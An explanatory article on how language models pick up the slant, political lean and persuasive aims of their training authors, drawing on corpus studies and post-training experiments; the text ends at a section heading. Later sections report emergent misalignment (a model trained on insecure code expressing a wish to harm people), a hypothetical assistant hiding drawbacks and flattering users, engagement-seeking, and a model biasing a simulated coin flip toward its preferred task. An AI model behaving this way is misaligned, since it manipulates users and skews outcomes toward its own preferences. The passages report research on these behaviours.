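# How language models inherit the slant and aims of the authors they learn from, and whether the common content can be separated out

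## How a language model learns from text by many authors

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It produces sentences, answers and whole conversations by repeatedly picking a likely fragment and adding it to the document. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Developers train a model by having it predict trillions of words that other people wrote and adjusting its internal numbers so that the predictions match the text more closely, rather than by typing in facts.

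Those people wrote to report, sell, persuade, govern or win an argument on a forum. To predict their text well, a program has to learn grammar and geography, and also who tends to write what. How far do the authors' leanings and aims carry over into the answers a model gives? Does the text contain a part that reflects the world they all share, and could someone separate that part from the rest?

### Where the text comes from

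Most of the training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived public web pages since 2008, released 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) puts the full archive at more than 10 pebibytes (over ten million gigabytes) and lists GPT-3, BLOOM and Falcon among the models trained on it, either directly or through cleaned-up versions.

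Developers rarely train on a raw web crawl. To build the training corpus, they remove spam, near-copies and pages that an automatic classifier scores as poor, then add computer code, books and academic papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents how one corpus was built. It contains about 6 trillion tokens, or word fragments, 76% of them from Common Crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a smaller open model, reports a corpus of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% from the web.

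Developers decide how much each kind of text counts. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends of topics and used the results to predict which blend would do best on a set of tests. The resulting blend had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within a topic, the team included the best-scoring pages several times. One example curve in the paper drops the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. The weight a page gets doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

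Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that a company can publish a model's internal numbers and still keep its training data private. Even an open corpus is hard to inspect. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues built a search engine over the training text of Apertus, an open Swiss model, and indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens. That was about double the size of the largest earlier index of the kind.

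### Predicting the next token

A token is a common word or a piece of a word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D/EEP/SEE/K. In training, the model takes in a stretch of text and puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training program then looks up the token the author actually wrote and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base two, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss:

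L(p̂) = E_{x∼p} [ −log p̂(x) ]

Here p is the distribution of text in the corpus and p̂ is the model's distribution. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce L, which is lowest when p̂ equals p. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a good language model as one that stays faithful to the distribution of text. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the model's predictions should converge on the true ones given enough data, a large enough network and successful optimisation. A model that has had next-token training on the corpus but no further training is called a base model.

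Base models imitate human writing fairly closely. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models write the human's next turn in Reddit threads and chatbot logs, then compared the output with what people had written. On a scale where 1 means statistically indistinguishable, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97. The test covers conversational English and open models of modest size, so it is better evidence about manner of writing than about factual content.

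The match does not hold for rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every document is correct. No author's slant causes these errors, so any study of slant has to exclude them.

### The corpus as a mixture of sources

Call whoever stands behind a document its source: an author, an outlet, a company, a state. Let w be the state of the world, π_s the share of the corpus that comes from source s, and p(x | w, s) the probability that source s, in that world, writes text x. The corpus as a whole then follows

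p(x | w) = Σ_s π_s p(x | w, s)

and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces this sum. Training text supplies x. It does not supply w, and it supplies s only where a developer adds labels or the text gives its origin away.

In use, a prompt is evidence about who is writing, and the prediction becomes

p(next token | prompt) = Σ_s p(s | prompt) p(next token | prompt, s)

where p(s | prompt) is proportional to π_s times the probability that source s would write such a prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out this form with hidden "concepts" in place of sources, such as the standard layout of a Wikipedia biography. Kang and colleagues put the author's hidden state (emotions, beliefs, goals) in the same slot. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, uses a weighted sum of authors' writing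 styles.

In a hypothetical example, source A supplies 70% of the text about a claim and affirms the claim 90% of the time. Source B supplies the other 30% and affirms it 20% of the time. Without any cue about which source is writing, the model affirms the claim with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If the question is written in a style four times as likely to come from B as from A, A's weight stays at 0.7 and B's rises to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Dividing each by the total of 1.9 gives 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B, so the model answers yes with probability 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.2, or about 0.46. The question contains no new facts, but because it sounds like B, the answer moves from leaning yes to leaning slightly no.

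Truth is not a separate input to either figure. The state of the world matters only through its effect on what A and B wrote, and the rates of 90% and 20% already include any such effect.

The loss penalises a model for being more accurate than its corpus. Suppose the claim is true, but authors affirm it in only 69% of mentions. A model that affirms it with probability 0.99 incurs an average penalty of about 2.07 bits per mention, against 0.89 bits for a model that affirms it with probability 0.69. A model that could always tell source A from source B would lower the average to 0.54 bits.

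Networks can learn to tell which type of author wrote a text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) made up an encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author: A-types, who believe one set of propositions, B-types, who believe a different set, and O-types, who believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. Partway through an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the author's type 98% of the time. Starting the network from the average A-type state made it produce A-type propositions 89% of the time.

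Without a prompt, the network wrote articles that fitted an A-type author 31% of the time, a B-type author 33%, and only an O-type author 36%, close to the even thirds in its training data. Andreas concludes that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition, since the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates.

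### Assistants and web search

Most people use an assistant, which developers make from a base model by post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the usual stages, in which the model first imitates example dialogues and is then trained toward answers that humans or other AI systems prefer. The Olmo team, like many others, adds a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

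On one influential view, these stages add little knowledge and mainly teach format and style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes the related view that a base model can simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formula, post-training would shift p(s | prompt) toward authors who sound like a helpful expert, without changing what those authors write.

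Post-training does change answers, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that it reduces some errors that base models copy from their corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also makes models match human text less closely; the instruction-tuned models that Kang and colleagues tested scored well below their base versions. The mixture formula therefore describes a base model and is a starting point for describing an assistant.

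Many assistants can also search the web while they answer, which is called retrieval, as distinct from recall of what the model learned in training. A misleading page can distort an answer either way, but in recall it competes with everything else in the corpus on that topic, and in retrieval with only the few other pages that the search returned.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies conflicts between supplied documents, using invented facts so that models could not settle the conflicts from their training. Models preferred sources with a reputation for credibility, but repeating a less favoured source's information could reverse that preference.

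### Slant, persuasive intent and coordinated content

Slant is a source's systematic tendency to select, frame or misstate facts in one direction. Suppose a pressure vessel bursts at a factory and injures three workers. A union newsletter correctly reports that management had twice postponed maintenance, but omits that a worker had switched off an alarm. The newsletter covers most accidents this way, so it has a slant. The slant need not be deliberate, since the editor may sincerely think that the postponed maintenance is the most important part of the story.

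The company's press release gives the correct number of injured, praises the emergency crew and calls the burst an isolated incident. Its author wants customers to keep ordering. This persuasive intent is separate from the words, since a historian of the plant could write the same sentences without trying to sell anything. A model may learn to predict and produce the phrase "isolated incident" in a press release without acquiring anything like the author's aim.

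Then forty news sites run the same account, with the same three injured, and add that the plant had passed its inspection in March. All forty copied one script from the ministry of industry. This is coordinated content, meaning documents that look independent but that one actor scripted, copied or commissioned. The script may be accurate, but copying it makes one source count as forty. If the corpus holds these 42 documents at equal length and nobody removes the copies, the ministry's share is 40/42, about 95%. A reader who knew that only three parties had spoken might have started by giving each a third of the weight.

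Real documents combine slant, coordination and persuasive intent. The press release is slanted too, and the ministry surely wanted something. But the remedies differ because the problems affect different parts of the formula. Slant is a property of p(x | w, s), while coordination inflates π_s. Persuasive intent is one cause of slant, and it affects the model only through the traces it leaves in the text.

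All the accounts agree that a vessel burst and injured three people. We hope to find such points of agreement in the common component, the part of a corpus's content that depends on the state of the world and not on which source is writing. However, agreement does not prove that a claim belongs to the common component, and recovering w from text requires further assumptions about how the sources differ.

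### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting models to inherit the slant of their sources comes down to this:

1. What authors write depends on their interests.
2. The loss rewards a model for predicting that dependence.
3. The loss marks neither source nor truth.
4. So a model's default answers, those it gives with no cue about who is writing, follow the weighted mix of its sources.

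Authors' interests shape their writing, but not all of it. A multiplication table, for example, is the same whoever prints it. Andreas models authors as agents who write to achieve something, but allows that some text has no particular intention behind it and that machines generate some of it.

The second premise has good support. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) observes that a speaker's traits and values persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the text easier to predict. Networks make such inferences from real text as well as from toy encyclopedias. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer's opinion was favourable.

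Resnik illustrates the third premise with the word "nurse". Working in healthcare is part of the word's meaning, while the fact that "nurse" appears more often near "she" is about present-day society. Both are regularities in the text, and next-token training has no way to distinguish the two kinds.

The premise is still a little too strong, because truth can leave statistical traces. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a corpus in which some passages are entirely true and the others fill in attributes at random. Suppose half the passages are true and each attribute has ten possible values. A model that ignores the difference gives the correct value a probability of 0.55 everywhere. A model that detects the true passages can give it a probability of 1 in those passages, which lowers its loss. Training can therefore reward a model for tracking something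 like truth, even if nobody labels which passages are true. But the false values in this corpus are random, whereas a party line is as predictable as a fact, and this calculation gives no reason for a model to treat those two differently.

The fourth premise matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) supports it. The experimenters invented 100 people and trained existing models further, varying how often each biographical cue appeared with the right or the wrong person. More exposure to a pairing strengthened the model's preference for it in all nine combinations of model and random seed, though the average effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama.

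*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) presents evidence against this, using mathematics problems that each appear in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct solution exactly half the time. Models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer it more often, so something besides frequency must influence their preference, at least in mathematics.

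## Slant: how the leanings of sources appear in a model's answers

### Slant, lopsided facts and missing voices

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, give an equation that makes the idea of slant exact. They apply it to whole bodies of news, but it fits a single source just as well:

x_i = z_i + β + ε_i

Here z_i is the real state of affairs in case i, x_i is the source's report of it, and ε_i is random error that averages out over many cases. The slant β is the error that doesn't average out. If source s makes up a share π_s of a corpus and has slant β_s, the average report on case i is z_i + Σ_s π_s β_s.

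Suppose a mayor promised to repair 100 schools and finished ten on time. A newspaper that reports all 90 missed deadlines and all ten successes prints mostly bad news, but its β is zero because its coverage matches the facts. If it regularly leaves out the successes, it has a slant. Now suppose the paper does slant against the mayor, and a second paper slants equally in the mayor's favor. If the second paper puts its articles behind a paywall, a web crawler collects only the first. The corpus is then slanted against the mayor, even though neither paper's articles have changed. This is unequal representation, and it works through π_s. It also arises when one group of people writes more than another, or when a quality filter keeps more of one kind of site.

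Many political questions, such as how many migrants a country should admit, have no z_i to compare an answer with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because bias means distance from a true value, and nobody has a good definition of the neutral position. The paper instead places models on the same scale as people, and the result depends on which group they are compared with. The tested models look moderate next to members of Congress, but all fall on the Democratic side next to ordinary voters. On such questions, one can measure a model's lean relative to a group, but not its slant as the equation defines it.

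Slant can also be hard to identify in answers to questions of fact. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tended to lean left when trained on popular truthfulness datasets. This could be because the true statements in those datasets fit left-wing positions more often, or because the people who compiled the datasets chose statements with a slant.

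### The political content of training data

Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political lean of training corpora directly. They began with Olmo 2, randomly sampling about 300,000 documents from its main training corpus and 200,000 from the more selective corpus used after it. They left out code and non-English text. A later version of the study covers Olmo 3 and adds two models with different corpora, Falcon2 and Pythia.

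Language models labelled each document as left, right or neutral, where "neutral" includes all documents unrelated to politics. Their instructions were to consider word choice ("death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasises or omits.

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a political side, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a ratio of 1.66 to 2.55 in the four pretraining corpora, 6.29 in Olmo 3's example answers and 4.47 in its preference data. The average ratio across all six datasets was a little over 3.

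The true ratio may be higher, because one of the two classifying models recognised 73% of the right-leaning articles in a hand-labelled set of news articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones. The researchers also ran a check that needs no hand labels. They counted documents from news outlets of known leaning and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. But their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so the count is better evidence for the direction of the imbalance than for its size.

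None of this measures β. A left-leaning document may be accurate, and part of the imbalance comes from whose writing gets into the corpus. Among the most common websites in Olmo 2's main corpus, news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. In the more selective corpus, those shares were 14% and 1%, and blogs supplied a fifth of the right-leaning documents. A filter that favours professional news can therefore change which side's best writing a model is trained on, even if nobody designed the filter with politics in mind.

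To compare the documents with the models, the researchers then classified the documents' stances on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order, and asked the models about the same issues. The correlation r between the two sets of stances is 1 when they line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Training data compared | r | Confidence interval |
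|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | later, more selective corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after example answers | example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The correlation between the data and the answers is already above 0.9 for the base model and barely rises afterwards, so Ceron and colleagues suggest that pretraining establishes the match.

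### From correlation to cause

Each of these correlations is based on eight points. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2's answers would probably match Olmo's corpus about as well as they match Falcon2's own. Documents and models mostly favour welfare, environmental protection and civil rights, and mostly oppose deregulation and strict migration limits. Any respondent with conventional left-of-centre views would get a high correlation, wherever the views came from. The correlations are what one would expect if models inherit their politics from the corpus, but they don't rule out another origin, and the researchers call them associative.

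To test whether text causes a model's slant, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answers change. Shangbin Feng and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) by training existing models further on partisan text. According to Bladon and Bent's summary in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), the slant of the text predicted how the models behaved on contested topics. So text can shift a model's politics, though Ceron and colleagues, who reviewed this and similar experiments, describe the shifts as slight.

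In the same year, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' answers with opinion polls. According to Bladon and Bent, the answers correlated with the demographic profile of people who are over-represented in web text. This finding is about who writes (π_s), and it would hold even if all of those people wrote with complete candour. Together the two studies made the corpus the standard explanation for a model's politics. Later researchers still accepted that text matters, but began to doubt that pretraining text explains an assistant's views.

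The most thorough way to change a corpus is to replace it, and several groups have done so by training models from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one such project, for Polish text from before 1918, and lists another, Ranke-4B, a set of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) counts among the largest of these models, learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law published before 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from before 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

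The builders take several steps to keep modern knowledge out of their models. Talkie's team avoided AI-based text recognition, which can insert modern facts into old pages. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers used in post-training to vocabulary from the historical documents, and wrote a test of 2,344 events to measure TypewriterLM's knowledge and check whether it stops at the cut-off date. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 is no substitute, because later knowledge still affects its answers, according to *Time Machine Experiments*.

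A base model trained only on old text can get its outlook only from that text. This makes period models the cleanest case of inheritance, although testing them on events measures inherited knowledge more directly than inherited opinion. Period models also inherit the period's unequal representation, since a corpus from 1913 contains the views of people who could get into print.

### Post-training as the rival explanation

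If an assistant's politics came mainly from the corpus, its base model should have much the same politics. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with US survey questions about policy, scoring the answers on a scale where voters who call themselves strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party, while Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.7. After post-training, all three scored near −2.75, a leftward shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. The base models also gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, whereas the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

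Bladon and Bent found something similar in foreign affairs. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had seven pairs of base and post-trained models choose which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the scenarios where the choice usually flipped. The base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which learned mainly from Chinese-language text, was neutral about China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

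Six of the seven models moved toward their maker's side of the divide between China and the West, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. So the study shows that post-training can create a national preference that the base model didn't display, but not that it usually does.

A neutral score does not prove that a base model is free of slant. Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't bring out. Tam (2026) gives examples in *The Neutral Mask*, where she had the base model Llama 3.1 8B complete unfinished sentences. The model wrote in the Heritage Foundation's own voice when the sentence was about that conservative think tank, and continued with "we" when it was about the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The model also called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster.

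The mixture formula predicts this. When a question gives no cue about who is writing, opposing partisan slants can cancel out, so a base model may score near the centre even though it reproduces the slant of every source it learned from.

The post-trained Llama answered the same prompts with descriptions and lists of arguments on both sides. Tam scored both models' activations along a direction that separates Democratic from Republican tweets. Across 84 prompts, post-training shrank the range of scores to less than a quarter of what it had been, but the direction could still steer the model's text. She had found the direction in the post-trained model, so the base model's scores along it aren't a reliable measure of left or right leaning.

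Tam also questions whether assistants lean left at all. Questionnaires force a model to agree or disagree, and she suspects that the forced answers happen to coincide with progressive positions. There is some support for this:

- In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose after post-training from 3% to 22% in Gemma, from 0% to 11% in Llama and from 5% to 16% in Qwen.
- Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, had four assistants summarise 1,018 political news reports neutrally. Most summaries were about equally similar to left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events, with GPT slightly to the left and Gemini slightly to the right.
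- *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used a design in which a model that merely favours, say, the first option scores near zero. The larger post-trained models still leaned left and libertarian, but many small displacements turned out to be weak signals.

Format can't fully explain the slant, however. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models over long role-plays, and seven leaned left, by 19 to 39 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not significantly.

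One possible reason is that developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these usual goals of post-training rest on moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-liberal principles. If so, balanced data would not produce a balanced assistant. A simpler reason is that post-training also uses text, which may carry its writers' slant. In Ceron and colleagues' count, Olmo 3's example answers contained little politics but had the most lopsided ratio of all, and they took a stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. The base model already leaned the same way, but more weakly.

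Arbitrary choices show a similar split between the effects of pretraining and post-training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 to make random choices, such as naming a popular butterfly, for which it chose the monarch every time. They then checked whether the model kept its favourite in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Favourites that persisted accounted for 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% after all post-training, while favourites that depended on the wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. These preferences are not political, but the result suggests that the persistent ones come mostly from the corpus and that post-training adds many superficial ones.

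This evidence suggests that a model learns partisan voices and associations from its training corpus, and that post-training strongly influences which voice it uses by default. The premise that default answers follow the weighted mix of sources describes base models fairly well but assistants poorly.

### Is inherited bias unavoidable?

Could better post-training remove what the corpus put in? Resnik argues that it can't, because harmful bias follows from what a language model is. He uses "bias" in a wider sense than slant. His starting definition compares two distributions over a system's outputs, one that takes the input a into account and one that ignores it:

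B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the input makes no difference, D is zero and the bias is infinite, as with a judge who gives the same verdict whatever the evidence. The formula doesn't take into account whether the output is true. For harmful bias, Resnik compares the system's output with the output it would give without information it ought not to use, such as a person's race.

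The argument starts from his point that word statistics, such as those for "nurse", don't separate what a word means from what happens to be common in society. A model that learns the hidden structure behind human text therefore picks up prejudice and misinformation along with grammar and physics.

Post-training comes too late to sort them. It relies on the judgements of a few raters, who have their own biases, and it penalises the model for moving too far from its base version, because a model that does so can start to produce gibberish that scores well. As evidence, Resnik cites experiments by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in flattering terms but still made prejudiced decisions about people who wrote in their dialect. Tam's finding that a partisan direction remained intact beneath neutral answers is consistent with this.

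Resnik's claim about word statistics is the weak point in his argument. People write "male nurse" without seeing a contradiction, but they hardly ever write about a nurse whose job has nothing to do with healthcare. They also write articles that criticise the stereotype. Learning these differences in the text improves a model's predictions. Andreas's small network did learn to tell types of author apart without labels. Resnik admits he has no proof that models miss the distinctions he cares about. He replies that describing a distinction in words is no evidence that a model's internal representations reflect it, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think they do.

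That is a reasonable demand, but it leaves open whether the slant can be separated out. Resnik's argument does establish that nothing in next-token training pushes a model to discard a slant that helps it predict. A model could still represent the slant as belonging to certain authors, which would give developers a starting point for separating it out. Resnik limits his conclusion to models that learn from one huge, unselected body of text with no other evidence about the world.

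### Slanted news in the prompt

Slant can also reach an answer through documents that a model reads while answering. Khandoga and colleagues measured this with 111 questions about the war in Ukraine from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Sixty-five were territorial, such as whether Russia would control a certain town by a certain date, and 46 were diplomatic. Four models made about 93,000 predictions of where the market price would stand between six hours and seven days later. The price works as a probability, so a prediction of 30% is 5 percentage points too high if the price turns out to be 25%.

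The researchers varied what the models could read. The table shows the models' average error on territorial questions seven days ahead, compared with assuming that the price won't change. Negative numbers mean the model did better than that assumption.

| What the model saw | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: market overview and current price data | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% | −10.4% |
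| B: A plus a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% | −8.2% |
| C: A plus English-language news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% | −9.6% |
| D: chart, English news, war map and traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% | −9.4% |
| D plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% | not run |

The English material made all three ordinary models less accurate by leading them to overestimate the chance of a capture by more. Their average overestimate rose from 2.0 points with only the overview and prices to 3.4 with the full English material. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 for GPT-5-mini, both clearly significant, but only 0.5 for Flash, which could be chance. On diplomatic questions, the same kind of material did not make the models less accurate.

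When the English material shifted a prediction toward capture, the shift was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The control model's training data came from after the events and so in effect included the outcomes, as its good scores confirm. Its shifts toward capture were still wrong 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the error comes mainly from the text, not from the models' lack of information.

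The 64–72% figure needs some caution because the researchers compare it with a coin flip, but only three of the 65 territorial questions ended in a yes. Market prices for questions that end in a no tend to fall toward zero, so most upward shifts, including the control model's, would probably be wrong whatever caused them. The change between conditions A and D is better evidence because it compares the same model on the same questions.

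Market prices, the main benchmark for the models' errors, are also biased. They overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points, so the models' real distortion is probably larger than reported. Even so, directional bias makes up only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error, and the rest is scatter.

Some of the apparent slant may reflect real differences between what Russia and Ukraine were doing. In the models' written reasoning, "advance into" appears 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine, and "if Russia succeeds" appears 60 times while "if Ukraine succeeds" never appears. Russia was the side trying to take towns, so accurate reporting would also pair it with verbs of attack. The verbs alone therefore can't show a slant, and the comparison with prices or outcomes is needed.

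The experiment measures the effect of text in the prompt and doesn't directly test what models absorb in training. Condition A comes closest to doing so because the model has little information beyond its training and the price data, but the study can't separate their effects.

Adding Ukrainian sources, mostly posts by military bloggers, lowered the overestimate by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This undid 57% of the shift in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18% in GPT-5-mini and 4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy improved on average, but not significantly. The added sources were all written from the Ukrainian side, so they may have corrected the estimates by offsetting one slant with another. This moves the average in the right direction only if the second slant is opposite and not too large. On diplomatic questions, where the bloggers offered little information, the same sources made both Gemini 2.5 models almost 6%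 less accurate.

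## Persuasive intent: whether a model takes on its authors' aims or only their words

An editor can slant a story without noticing. Advertisers, campaigners and press officers set out to change what readers believe or do, and they supply a good deal of the web. A model that learns from them might pick up their skill, their habit of taking sides, or their goal. People who worry about persuasive training text often treat these as one thing, but each needs its own evidence:

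- Persuasive skill means that a model writes persuasively when the prompt calls for it. To test for it, ask for an advertisement and measure whether readers change their choices.
- A persuasive default means that a model takes a persuader's side when the prompt only asks for information. To test for it, ask neutral questions and compare the answers with those of a model that never saw the persuader's text.
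- An inherited aim means that a model works toward what the persuader wanted, in situations that the text never covered.

A test for an inherited aim needs a case where the persuader's usual words no longer serve its purpose. Suppose a company praises its Aurora mattress in every advertisement, then stops making the Aurora and starts earning its money from mattress repairs. A model that learned only the words will keep recommending the Aurora. If the model has taken on the company's aim, then once told of the change it will start giving people reasons to get their old mattresses repaired, even when nothing in the prompt suggests that the company is writing.

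### Why predicting text rewards inferring aims

The main argument that models learn anything about aims comes from Andreas, whose toy encyclopedia dealt only with beliefs. For real text, he borrows a standard philosophical account of action. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and writes an utterance U:

(B, D) ∼ p_agent,  I ∼ p(I | B, D),  U ∼ p(U | I)

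The corpus contains only U. But suppose a document begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and botany won't predict the rest very well. A good prediction depends on what else a person with this belief is likely to believe. The argument goes like this:

1. Authors choose their words to get something they want, given what they believe.
2. The opening of a document is therefore evidence about its author's beliefs and wants, which are in turn evidence about how the document continues.
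3. Next-token training rewards any internal state that improves the prediction.
4. So a capable network will come to represent authors' beliefs and aims, and what it writes will depend on those representations.

Experiments support the last step in simple cases. In the network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews, the unit that tracked the reviewer's opinion distinguished good star ratings from bad ones with 92% accuracy. When the experimenters held the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote correspondingly favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas also describes an experiment on stories about laboratory work, in which Li and colleagues edited a network's representation of a beaker to make it empty. The network then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. Andreas calls such findings narrow slices of belief and intention, each useful for a particular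 task.

The argument applies to whichever author the model is imitating. It gives no reason to expect one author's aim to carry over into text written as another author, and the training loss discourages this. Suppose a rival's advertisements name the rival's own mattress 99% of the time and the Aurora 1% of the time. A model that predicts these rates incurs an average penalty of about 0.08 bits per mention, while one that gives the Aurora a 50% chance each time incurs 1 bit.

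If one copywriter loves the Aurora and another thinks it is rubbish, but they write identical copy, a model can't learn this difference in training unless the corpus also includes other evidence, such as their private emails.

### One model, many characters

Many researchers describe a base model as a simulator, which continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be writing or speaking but has no stake in what that person wants. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether it likes them. A model playing a friendly assistant will say yes, and the same model playing Darth Vader will threaten to destroy them. Neither answer shows how the model itself feels about the user.

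On the simulator view, persuasive aims belong to the characters a model writes. A base model can write a tobacco company's press release and then the speech of the lawyer suing the company, and it can write a story where a salesman fails as easily as one where he succeeds. The view therefore predicts that a base model, at least, will have plenty of persuasive skill but no inherited aim. Its default stance depends on which character the prompt suggests.

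An assistant is different because post-training favours one character. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers described this character in little detail, so models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about language models.

Marks and colleagues propose that each post-training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This explains why models trained to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people. The wider change disappeared when experimenters kept the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code. Someone who slips in insecure code unasked may well be malicious, whereas someone who writes it on request is just following instructions.

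If the rule is right, it suggests how a model could acquire something close to a persuader's aim. Suppose a developer trains a model on example answers that keep steering neutral questions toward a sponsor's products. The character most likely to answer that way is an undercover salesperson, so the model might also start hiding drawbacks or flattering users in conversations unrelated to the sponsor. This prediction extrapolates from the result on insecure code, and it depends on the examples being in the Assistant's own voice. A mattress advertisement in the pretraining corpus is evidence about its copywriter but provides very little evidence about the Assistant.

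Marks and colleagues also consider aims that belong to no character. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it. That aim would come from the developer's reward, not from the people who wrote the training text.

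One reported experiment resembles a test for an aim outside the Assistant's usual role. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a task the model tends to choose, and tails means a harmful one. The text breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model must continue the user's sentence. In one example, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

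Across 50 versions of the experiment, the model generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. Its base model, which had learned from all the same web authors, typically gave both results about even odds. Post-training had therefore produced a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle whether all of an assistant's aims belong to its character.

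### A model trained on millions of advertisements

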